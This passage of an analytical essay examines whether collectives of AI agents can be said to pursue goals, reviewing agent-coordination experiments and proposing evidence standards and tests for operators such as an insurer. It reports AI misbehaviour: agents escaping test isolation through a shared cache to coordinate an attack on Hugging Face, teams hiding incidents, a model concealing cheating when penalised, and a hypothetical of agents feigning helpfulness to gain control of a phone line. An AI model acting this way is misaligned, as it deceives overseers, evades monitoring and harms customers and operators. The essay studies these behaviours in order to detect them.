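The result is harder to apply to language models, whose weights also stay fixed while people use them. Suppose an agent reads that customers no longer care about price, and raises its price. We could say that it has a new policy, or that its old policy already specified this response to such news. On the second description, Proposition 16 would rule out a collective agent however cleverly the group adapted. The mathematics doesn't determine which description to choose, so the proposition gives little reassurance about agents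 that read about their circumstances.

Proposition 16 implies that, under its assumptions, a group can be a non-trivial agent only if some member's policy responds to something. Elster's demand for feedback is stronger, because he wanted the policy to respond to the effect that supposedly explains it.

### Five countries and a thousand voters

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and lose from the world total. The researchers changed how much individual citizens gained, as a tax might, and tested whether they could predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent with its own utility. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to map the citizens' preferences to the countries' preferences, then tested it on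 500 new changes. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels.

| How each country decides | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG voting: citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country maximizes the total | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting: the country takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
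| Random dictator: one randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is a check on the method, since a sum of these citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the researchers assumed for a country. Under random dictatorship, each country behaves like one agent in any single vote because every dictator is perfectly rational, but it is a different agent each time, and nobody can predict which.

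The comparison with the baseline also makes the one-agent model look better than it is. In that model, country *c* pollutes

*q*<sub>c</sub> = α<sub>c</sub>/2 − δ<sub>c</sub>*Q*

where *Q* is the world total, α<sub>c</sub> measures how much the country wants to pollute, and δ<sub>c</sub> how much it minds the total. The network can choose a new α for each country after every change. Whatever five pollution levels result, we can set each α to 2(*q*<sub>c</sub> + δ<sub>c</sub>*Q*), and those levels become exactly what five rational countries would choose. So the assumption that countries are agents doesn't rule out any outcome. The low errors may show only that a neural network can predict pollution from taxes. A better test would force one country to cut its pollution and check whether the others respond as their δ values predict, without adjusting any α.

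A related problem arises for single neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if we place no limits on the translation between them. Complex translations scored over 80% on a standard measure of fit even for untrained networks with random weights. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses what this means for philosophical accounts of computation. Jørgensen and colleagues leave the translation of interventions almost unrestricted because they think the right limits depend on the case. Anyone who uses their test therefore has to justify the limits they choose.

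Nobody has yet reported applying this framework to a group of language models. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest doing so, for example to check that two AI systems meant to argue against each other are not colluding. Their models describe agents that have reached an equilibrium, so they don't cover groups that are still learning or whose strategies cycle.

### Groups of language models that guess a number

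Experiments on language models have mostly used a different measure. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for *synergy*, which is information that several parts provide together but none provides alone. For example, if a hall light has a switch at each end, the position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, but the positions of both determine it.

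Riedl's groups had ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know how many others there were or what the others had guessed. If all ten react in the same way, the total jumps back and forth over the target, so they do better by taking different roles. One of Riedl's measures was

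*S* = I(*V*<sub>now</sub>; *V*<sub>next</sub>) − Σ I(*X*<sub>k,now</sub>; *V*<sub>next</sub>)

Here *V* is the group's error, *X*<sub>k</sub> is the guess of agent *k*, and I is how much information one quantity gives about another. A positive *S* means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' guesses do, even when we add up the information from each guess.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a personality, and in the third, they received a personality and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Taken together, the groups in every condition showed more synergy than shuffled versions of the same data. Only about 3.5% of groups passed the usual 5% significance test individually, which is no more than we would expect by chance, so the evidence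 for synergy comes from the pooled tests. The guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's later error only in the third condition, but groups in that condition did not win significantly more often.

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that we should call a system's behavior emergent only if it has synergy. They acknowledge that synergy has several definitions, none of them best for every purpose. The score *S* can also be negative in a group that has synergy, because it subtracts the same information repeatedly when agents behave alike, as copies of one model often do.

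Synergy is also a poor sign of a goal. The hall light has as much synergy as two switches can have, but it has no goal. Riedl similarly notes that synergy can arise in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thinking. Because the rules gave every agent the task of reaching the target, the experiment couldn't have revealed a goal that belonged only to the group. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) finds that simulated societies of language models usually give their members few or no individual objectives, so most of these experiments have the same limitation.

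Another version of the guessing game, in which players learn exactly how far off the total was, directly tests whether a group acts as one agent. A single player who controlled every guess would correct the whole error in the next round. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) found that human groups corrected about 77% of the error on average, and groups of language models about 139%. At those rates, a human group that is 20 too high would be about 5 too high after one round, while a group of language models would be about 8 too low.

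With exact feedback, human groups of two or three needed 4.3 rounds on average, and the language models, which date from 2024 and 2025, needed between 5.0 and 11.3. So neither kind of group behaved much like one rational player. In groups of ten or more, about a fifth of the human players kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer people adjusting at once, but none of the language models did this.

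### Agents that find each other's notes

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, learned much more about how agents worked together by changing the conditions they worked under. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to store notes. Two of the agents each had half of the numbers for one calculation, so neither could finish it alone. Nobody told the agents that other agents existed or that the store was shared.

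With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each agent usually saved its half to the shared store, looked at the store again, found the other half and gave the right answer. An observer could easily have described the pair as one agent that wanted the answer. The pair succeeded in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. When each agent instead had a private store that looked the same, the pair never succeeded.

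The instructions included a reminder to "check your workspace again before submitting". When the researchers removed it, the number of runs in which any agent read another's note fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. Without the reminder, the agents looked at the store only once, at the start, when it was empty. A single agent that had both numbers wouldn't have needed the reminder, so the one-agent description fails when the reminder is removed. The researchers' explanation fits the results both with and without it. Each agent was trying to get its own answer, and the reminder made it look at the store after the other had written there.

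Abrahamsson and colleagues also recount a July 2026 case in which agents in supposedly separate OpenAI test environments used a shared software cache as a message board. The evaluation organization METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents clearly coordinated, but they could have had one aim or many similar ones. Investigators could rerun the environments in isolation, give some agents a different task, and see whether those agents still joined in.

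### What successful prediction leaves open

Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of an agent closely resembles what Elster called a consequence law, which holds that a practice occurs whenever it would have a certain effect. A third factor can make such a law true, as with resignation in antiquity. We can rule that out by changing whether the practice would have the effect while holding the suspected factor fixed.

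Suppose we change only what an action would lead to, and the group changes its action as the one-agent model predicts. Then some causal path must run from the action's consequences to the group's choice. This is evidence that a mechanism exists, even though we can't yet describe it, and Elster's opponents could rarely provide such evidence. The inference holds only if the intervention changes nothing else. The voting simulation changed what citizens wanted, so its success would not show that such a path exists.

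Such a test also can't identify the kind of path involved, a limit Dennett acknowledged when he wrote that "having a good strategy is one thing; knowing why it works is another". A fleet of agents might switch to a cheaper way of working because the agents foresaw the saving, because an operator noticed it and rewrote their instructions, or because the operator kept only the cheapest teams. Elster would call the first two cases intentional and might accept the third as functional. A model that treats the fleet as one cost-cutting agent could predict the switch equally well in all three.

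Someone who only wants to know what the group will do next may not care about the difference. Dennett's view gives them a good reason to say that the group has a goal, as long as they say which interventions the prediction holds under. But they will need to know the mechanism when conditions change in untested ways. The one-agent model does not predict that the actor–critic pair stops pursuing reward if someone tampers with the critic, or that the two agents with half the numbers stop cooperating if someone deletes one sentence.

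Looking inside the system can help, but it has its own problems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of a single agent's behavior with attempts to read information about its goal from its internal activity. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither approach can measure goals objectively, because behavioral tests depend on how we define goals and agents, and internal readings depend on how we interpret internal states. In a group, much of the relevant activity takes place between the members, in messages and shared files that people can read and alter. Abrahamsson and colleagues found their mechanism by studying this activity, without looking inside any model.

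## Which evidence would license which claim

Abrahamsson and colleagues deleted one sentence from their agents' instructions and so discovered how the agents worked together. Most claims about an AI collective need an experiment, but different claims need different experiments. The table below sets out a standard of evidence for five of these claims. The standard is new, though it borrows from Elster, Cohen, Pettit and the work on collective agency.

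| Claim | Evidence needed | Rival explanations to exclude | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collective causes harm | Less harm when the same agents do the same work without affecting each other | The harm would have happened anyway; one faulty member; chance | Just as much harm without the interaction |
| The harm is resilient | The harm returns after a stated disturbance | The disturbance never took hold; a new outside cause | The harm stays away once the disturbance ends |
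| The pattern exists because of this effect | The pattern stops spreading, or fades, when its effect can no longer influence what people or training keep | A third factor; shared training; default settings; some other effect of the same pattern | The effect never influenced what people or training kept or copied |
| The collective is goal-directed toward the effect | The group reaches the same outcome by a new route when the usual one is blocked | One member's own goal; a person redirecting the agents; a fixed rule | Other routes are open and the group never takes them |
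| Someone in it represents the goal | An instruction, plan or message states the end, and changing it changes what the agents do | Role-play; a similar but different goal; words that have no influence on action | Changing the supposed goal changes nothing (this clears only the suspect tested) |

The claims get harder to establish further down the table, but a collective can meet a later standard without meeting an earlier one. The third claim still depends on the pattern having the effect. In *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences* (1990), the philosopher Harold Kincaid argued that much functionalism is bad science because of how it is carried out, not because it is flawed in principle. AcaWiki's summary of the paper describes a test with the same two parts: the practice must have the effect, and it must persist because of it.

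The third row is looser than Elster's definition, which requires that nobody intends or recognizes the effect. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa think this requirement was a bad mistake. Very few lasting practices have consequences that nobody notices, and a supposedly hidden benefit is hard to disprove. The table therefore separates the question of whether the effect keeps the pattern going from the question of whether anyone aims at it.

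### Tests for a collective that one firm controls

If the insurer wants to know why its agents keep customers from reaching staff, it first needs a fair comparison. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that outperforming a single query to a model does not show that a group of agents has collective intelligence. It calls for strong baselines, equal computing budgets and trials that remove parts of the group's structure. Comparisons of harm need the same controls, because agents that handle ten times as many messages have ten times as many chances to lose a document.

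The insurer also has to know how much its results vary by chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) tested agents on simulated retail tasks, using two designs for sharing information and one without sharing. On the first trial, one of the sharing designs sent the model requests equivalent to those sent without sharing, so any difference between those two designs' scores on that trial would be noise. The insurer could measure the noise in its own results by running the same arrangement twice.

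One test is to disturb the pattern. For two weeks, staff telephone every customer who is stuck between agents, then stop. If customers start going in circles again, the pattern is resilient to a temporary clearing of the backlog. This result would be expected, since the rules that produced the circle are still in force, and it would not support the claim that the agents are aiming at anything.

**The insurer can block the usual route** by stopping the telephone agent from sending anyone back to chat. If the group steers toward keeping customers from staff, it should find another way, such as asking for more forms or offering callbacks in the middle of the night. If it finds none, this counts against the claim only if another way was open, because a group may still have an aim that it has no means of pursuing. The insurer should also block an unimportant route elsewhere to see how often new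 obstacles appear for no particular reason.

**One test is to cut the suspected feedback path.** Suppose regional managers choose their routing every quarter based on the staffing bill. In half of the regions, chosen at random, the insurer charges a flat fee for staff, so that the circular routing no longer looks cheaper. If the routing stops spreading there but keeps spreading elsewhere, the savings were driving its spread. It may not disappear, because nothing removes the existing copies. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa compare such leftovers to the human appendix, which may remain through inertia after the selection that produced it has ended. A pattern that outlasts the cut could therefore still exist because of past savings, and only old records could show whether it does.

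One test is to **reverse the reward**, so that the insurer pays each region for every customer who reaches a person. As with the incident-hiding teams, a slow decline in the routing that keeps customers away would point to selection, and a sudden switch would point to agents that had pursued the old reward. If the routing continued despite the loss, the agents might want customers kept away for its own sake, but the routing would also continue if no selection was taking place. Distinguishing these two explanations would require a further test, such as blocking the route.

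The insurer replaces one agent at a time with another vendor's, keeping the instructions the same, and finally replaces all three. If the circle stops only when the telephone agent is replaced, the insurer has reason to examine that agent more closely. If the circle continues through every replacement, the cause is probably the instructions, the way the agents are connected, or something all the vendors' models share.

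**Varying the models and prompts.** To separate these possibilities, the insurer runs copies of the whole operation with different models and reworded instructions. It should also try a harmless subject. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) suggests such a comparison for experiments on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by a single AI system. A model with contradictory instructions may waver between finishing its work and shutting itself down, which looks alarming, but it may waver in the same way when it has to recommend one of two desserts. If the insurer's agents keep parcels from reaching a depot as reliably as they keep customers from reaching staff, the agents probably have no aim that concerns people.

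Repeated early losses that lead to later gains would suggest a planner, unless the agents' training scored them late enough to reward the early loss. For example, an insurer's AI agents might put many more customers through to a person for a month, until the insurer trusted them with the whole telephone line, and after that hardly anyone reached a person. A single case might be luck. A plan written before the loss would be much better evidence than an explanation written afterwards.

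These tests can narrow down where a goal-holder might be, but the insurer would still have to read instructions, messages and plans. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real incidents in online posts, does not count several things that resemble scheming, including mistakes due to limited ability, extended role-play about breaking free, and behavior that a user deliberately prompted, unless the AI went beyond what the prompt was designed to produce. Investigators therefore also need records of what the people involved did. Summerfield and colleagues recall the widely repeated report that GPT-4 tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker and deceive them into solving a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

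The seven tests require different kinds of access:

| Test | Records and access | If many firms own the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Disturb the pattern | Power to change the group's state; results before and after | Each firm can disturb only its own part |
| Block the usual route | Control of the route; logs of messages and tool use | Possible if one firm or a regulator controls the route |
| Cut the feedback path | Control of what the people who keep or copy agents can see; records of dropped agents | Impossible across a whole market |
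| Reverse the reward | Control of scores, contracts or renewals | Impossible unless a law or all the buyers change it |
| Replace members | The right to swap agents; saved instructions and memories | Each firm can replace only its own |
| Vary models and prompts | A copy of the whole group that researchers can rerun | Impossible on the live system |
| Look for early losses | Long records of costs and results; plans with dates | Impossible unless the firms pool their records |

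### When many firms own the agents

The developer of a closed system owns the logs and controls the agents, as *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) points out, but nobody has a central view of an open network. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each organization keeps its own logs, identity checks and monitoring, and these don't combine by default. A firm can't establish in advance who runs the agent it is dealing with or what that agent can do. If the insurer's three vendors kept separate logs under different customer numbers, each would see a customer arrive, receive a correct answer and leave, but none would see that the customer was going in a circle among them.

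*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need after an incident: the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Existing incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes incident analysis as being at an early stage. For a collective, investigators would also need a way to match different firms' records, such as a shared case number and synchronized clocks.

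Investigators would also need the records of discontinued agents. Imagine 100 teams of agents, 50 fast and 50 slow. In each group, 25 teams report incidents honestly and 25 hide them. The operator renews every team that is fast or reports few incidents, so it drops only the slow, honest ones. Among the 75 surviving teams, all the honest ones are fast, but only half of those that hide incidents are. Someone who had only the survivors' logs would conclude that hiding incidents slows teams down, although speed and hiding were unrelated among the original 100.

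Kincaid (2021), in *Mechanisms, good and bad*, describes the general form of this error, in which looking only at cases that share a result can create a correlation between its causes. Kincaid also warns against holding fixed a step that lies between the cause and the effect. Suppose hiding helps teams survive by making their reports short. An investigator who compares only teams with equally short reports might find that the operator renews honest and hiding teams equally often, and wrongly conclude that hiding doesn't help.

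Some tests need only records. In the number-guessing experiments, Riedl shuffled the data in two ways. One mixed up which agent had made which guess, which destroys any stable division of roles. The other shifted the agents' records in time relative to each other, which preserves each agent's habits but destroys any coordination between them. If a measure of coordination is just as high in the shifted data, the agents were probably not coordinating. Both shuffles require a record of every agent in every round.

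A real difference from the shifted data can also arise without coordination. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that many independent agents can make the same decision at the same moment because they all act on a common signal. A hundred trading agents that sell on the same news would look coordinated in the original records but not in the shifted ones. To distinguish a common signal from coordination, researchers would have to give the news to some agents later than others. If they can't, an outage that delays one firm's news feed might serve instead.

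### Four cases against the standard

Critch's production web is a story, so it can't provide the evidence that any row requires. The incident-hiding teams would meet the third row's requirement if hiding stopped spreading once the operator had an independent audit, but that result would not support the same claim about the fleet. The opinion populations meet the second row's requirement only where they get stuck on a harmful side, and they don't meet the third or fourth.

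Competing Q-learning programs satisfy the first two rows in simulations, and each program's strategy satisfies the third where a threat keeps prices high. The programs fail the fourth because they have no other way to reach high prices. Some language-model agents come closer to satisfying the fifth, since they write down plans to avoid price wars.

### Acting before anyone knows the mechanism

The standard governs what we say about a collective's aims. Acting on harm usually requires only a reasonable chance that the first claim is true, so we can often act before all this testing is finished. This matters to a critic who worries that an economy run by AI might be beyond anyone's control before the results came in. Suspending the document rule for a month might cost the insurer €10,000 and prevent €200,000 of harm if the rule is to blame. The suspension would then be worthwhile whenever the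 chance that the rule is to blame exceeds 5%, whether or not the agents want anything.

Whether the group is goal-directed would matter to the decision if the agents might work around the suspension. A group that pursues an outcome is more dangerous than one that reaches it by accident, because a partial fix may fail and the next attempt may be harder to notice. So a one-in-ten chance that a group is goal-directed can justify a stronger measure, such as shutting down all three agents at once. People who act for this reason can say that they suspect an aim and consider the risk too high, without claiming to have found one.

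Acting early can also produce evidence. If the insurer suspends the rule in half of its regions, chosen at random, it protects some customers immediately and learns whether the rule caused the harm. This is sensible when the harm is moderate and reversible, but leaving half of the regions unprotected for a comparison would be reckless if the harm could be catastrophic.

Claiming too much can also do harm. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. After Terrace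 published these results, funding for the field collapsed. Summerfield and colleagues want stricter methods because they take the risks from AI seriously. If researchers warned about collective aims and the behavior turned out to come from a prompt, the next warning could be easier to ignore.

### Cheap stories and endless mechanisms

We need evidence for a proposed mechanism, because plausible mechanisms are easy to invent. Managers might keep the circular routing because quiet staff seem happier, or because customers who give up don't complain. Each explanation supplies the path that Elster demanded, but Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out that sociologists have often assumed such paths without demonstrating them.

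A proposed explanation becomes useful when it implies that a particular change would make the pattern fade. If quiet staff are the reason the routing spreads, it should stop spreading in regions where managers see the savings but never meet their staff. If the savings are the reason, it should spread there as before. The table requires this kind of result, however plausible the explanation is.

Evidence about an intermediate step also makes rival explanations harder to defend. As Kincaid explains, someone who attributes a correlation between a cause and an effect to a third factor has to show how that factor accounts for both. If the intermediate step also correlates with both, the third factor has to account for all three. Suppose circular routing correlates with lower staffing bills, and lower bills correlate with renewal. A skeptic who thinks large firms simply tend to have both circular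 routing and high renewal rates must then also explain why lower bills correlate with each.

Like Cohen, Kincaid nevertheless denies that we always need the mechanism. The demand could go on forever, because every intermediate step creates two new causal claims, each needing its own mechanism. Kincaid thinks ruling out common causes can be enough, and the third row of the table likewise allows some steps to remain unknown. How much further to investigate depends on what we want to do. The insurer can stop once knowing another step would no longer change what it expects from a test or which remedy it chooses.

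### What nobody has found

A failed search for a mechanism may mean that none exists or that the search missed it. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* reports only that there was no detectable effect at the available statistical power, which leaves open whether there is an effect. To show that there is none, researchers would have to name the smallest effect that matters and collect enough data to exclude it.

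The same goes for tests that block a collective's route. If the collective finds another route in 6% of runs, there is still about a one in twenty chance that it will find none in 50 runs. After 50 failures, we could reasonably conclude that it doesn't usually find another route. If finding one even once in a hundred runs would be a disaster, we would need several hundred runs.

Jørgensen and colleagues proved a proposition about members with fixed policies. Where it applies, it rules out a non-trivial collective agent, so we don't need further runs to search for one.

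The distinction also affects who should have to prove what. A critic who says that a collective has an aim should provide evidence, and so should a company that says its agents have none. If the company deleted the logs or refuses to share them, it can say only that nobody has shown an aim. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep the relevant information and give it to investigators on request, which would make it harder for companies to benefit from not looking for evidence.

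Companies can also destroy evidence by accident. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behavior. A company that trains its agents to write harmless-looking plans may therefore lose one of the few places where it could find a goal-holder.

### Different causes need different remedies

Suppose the operator of the incident-hiding teams retrains its agents, so that only two of its 100 teams still hide incidents. If it goes on renewing teams as before, the odds that a team hides incidents grow by half every quarter. On average, about 26 teams would hide incidents after seven quarters and 54 after ten. The operator would have to keep retraining its agents until it based renewals on something else, such as an independent audit.

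Changing what is selected would do nothing for a group stuck on one opinion, because nobody is selecting its members. Testing members one by one wouldn't help either, because each agent can pass a safety test when questioned alone, as De Marzo and colleagues point out. Retraining could work if it strengthened the model's bias enough. In the worked example, where agents follow the majority with strength 2, their bias toward A would have to rise from 0.2 to more than 0.27.

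Changing the interactions might be easier. Suppose each agent saw an evenly balanced list instead of the true one on one turn in fifteen. According to De Marzo and colleagues' formula, a large group with the original bias could then no longer stay on B and would drift to A, which is an improvement only if A is the better side.

If a person wants the outcome, these remedies may not last. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping customers away from staff can replace the retrained agents or reconnect them differently. The insurer would have to change the bonus or replace the manager.

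The wrong remedy can also make things worse. Hiding each firm's prices from the other should help if pricing programs keep prices high through the threat of punishment. But in den Boer and colleagues' two-price simulations, letting random exploration fade more slowly made genuine threats much more common. A regulator who ordered longer exploration because the programs had merely failed to learn that a lower price would earn more might therefore end up with programs that had learned to punish price cuts.
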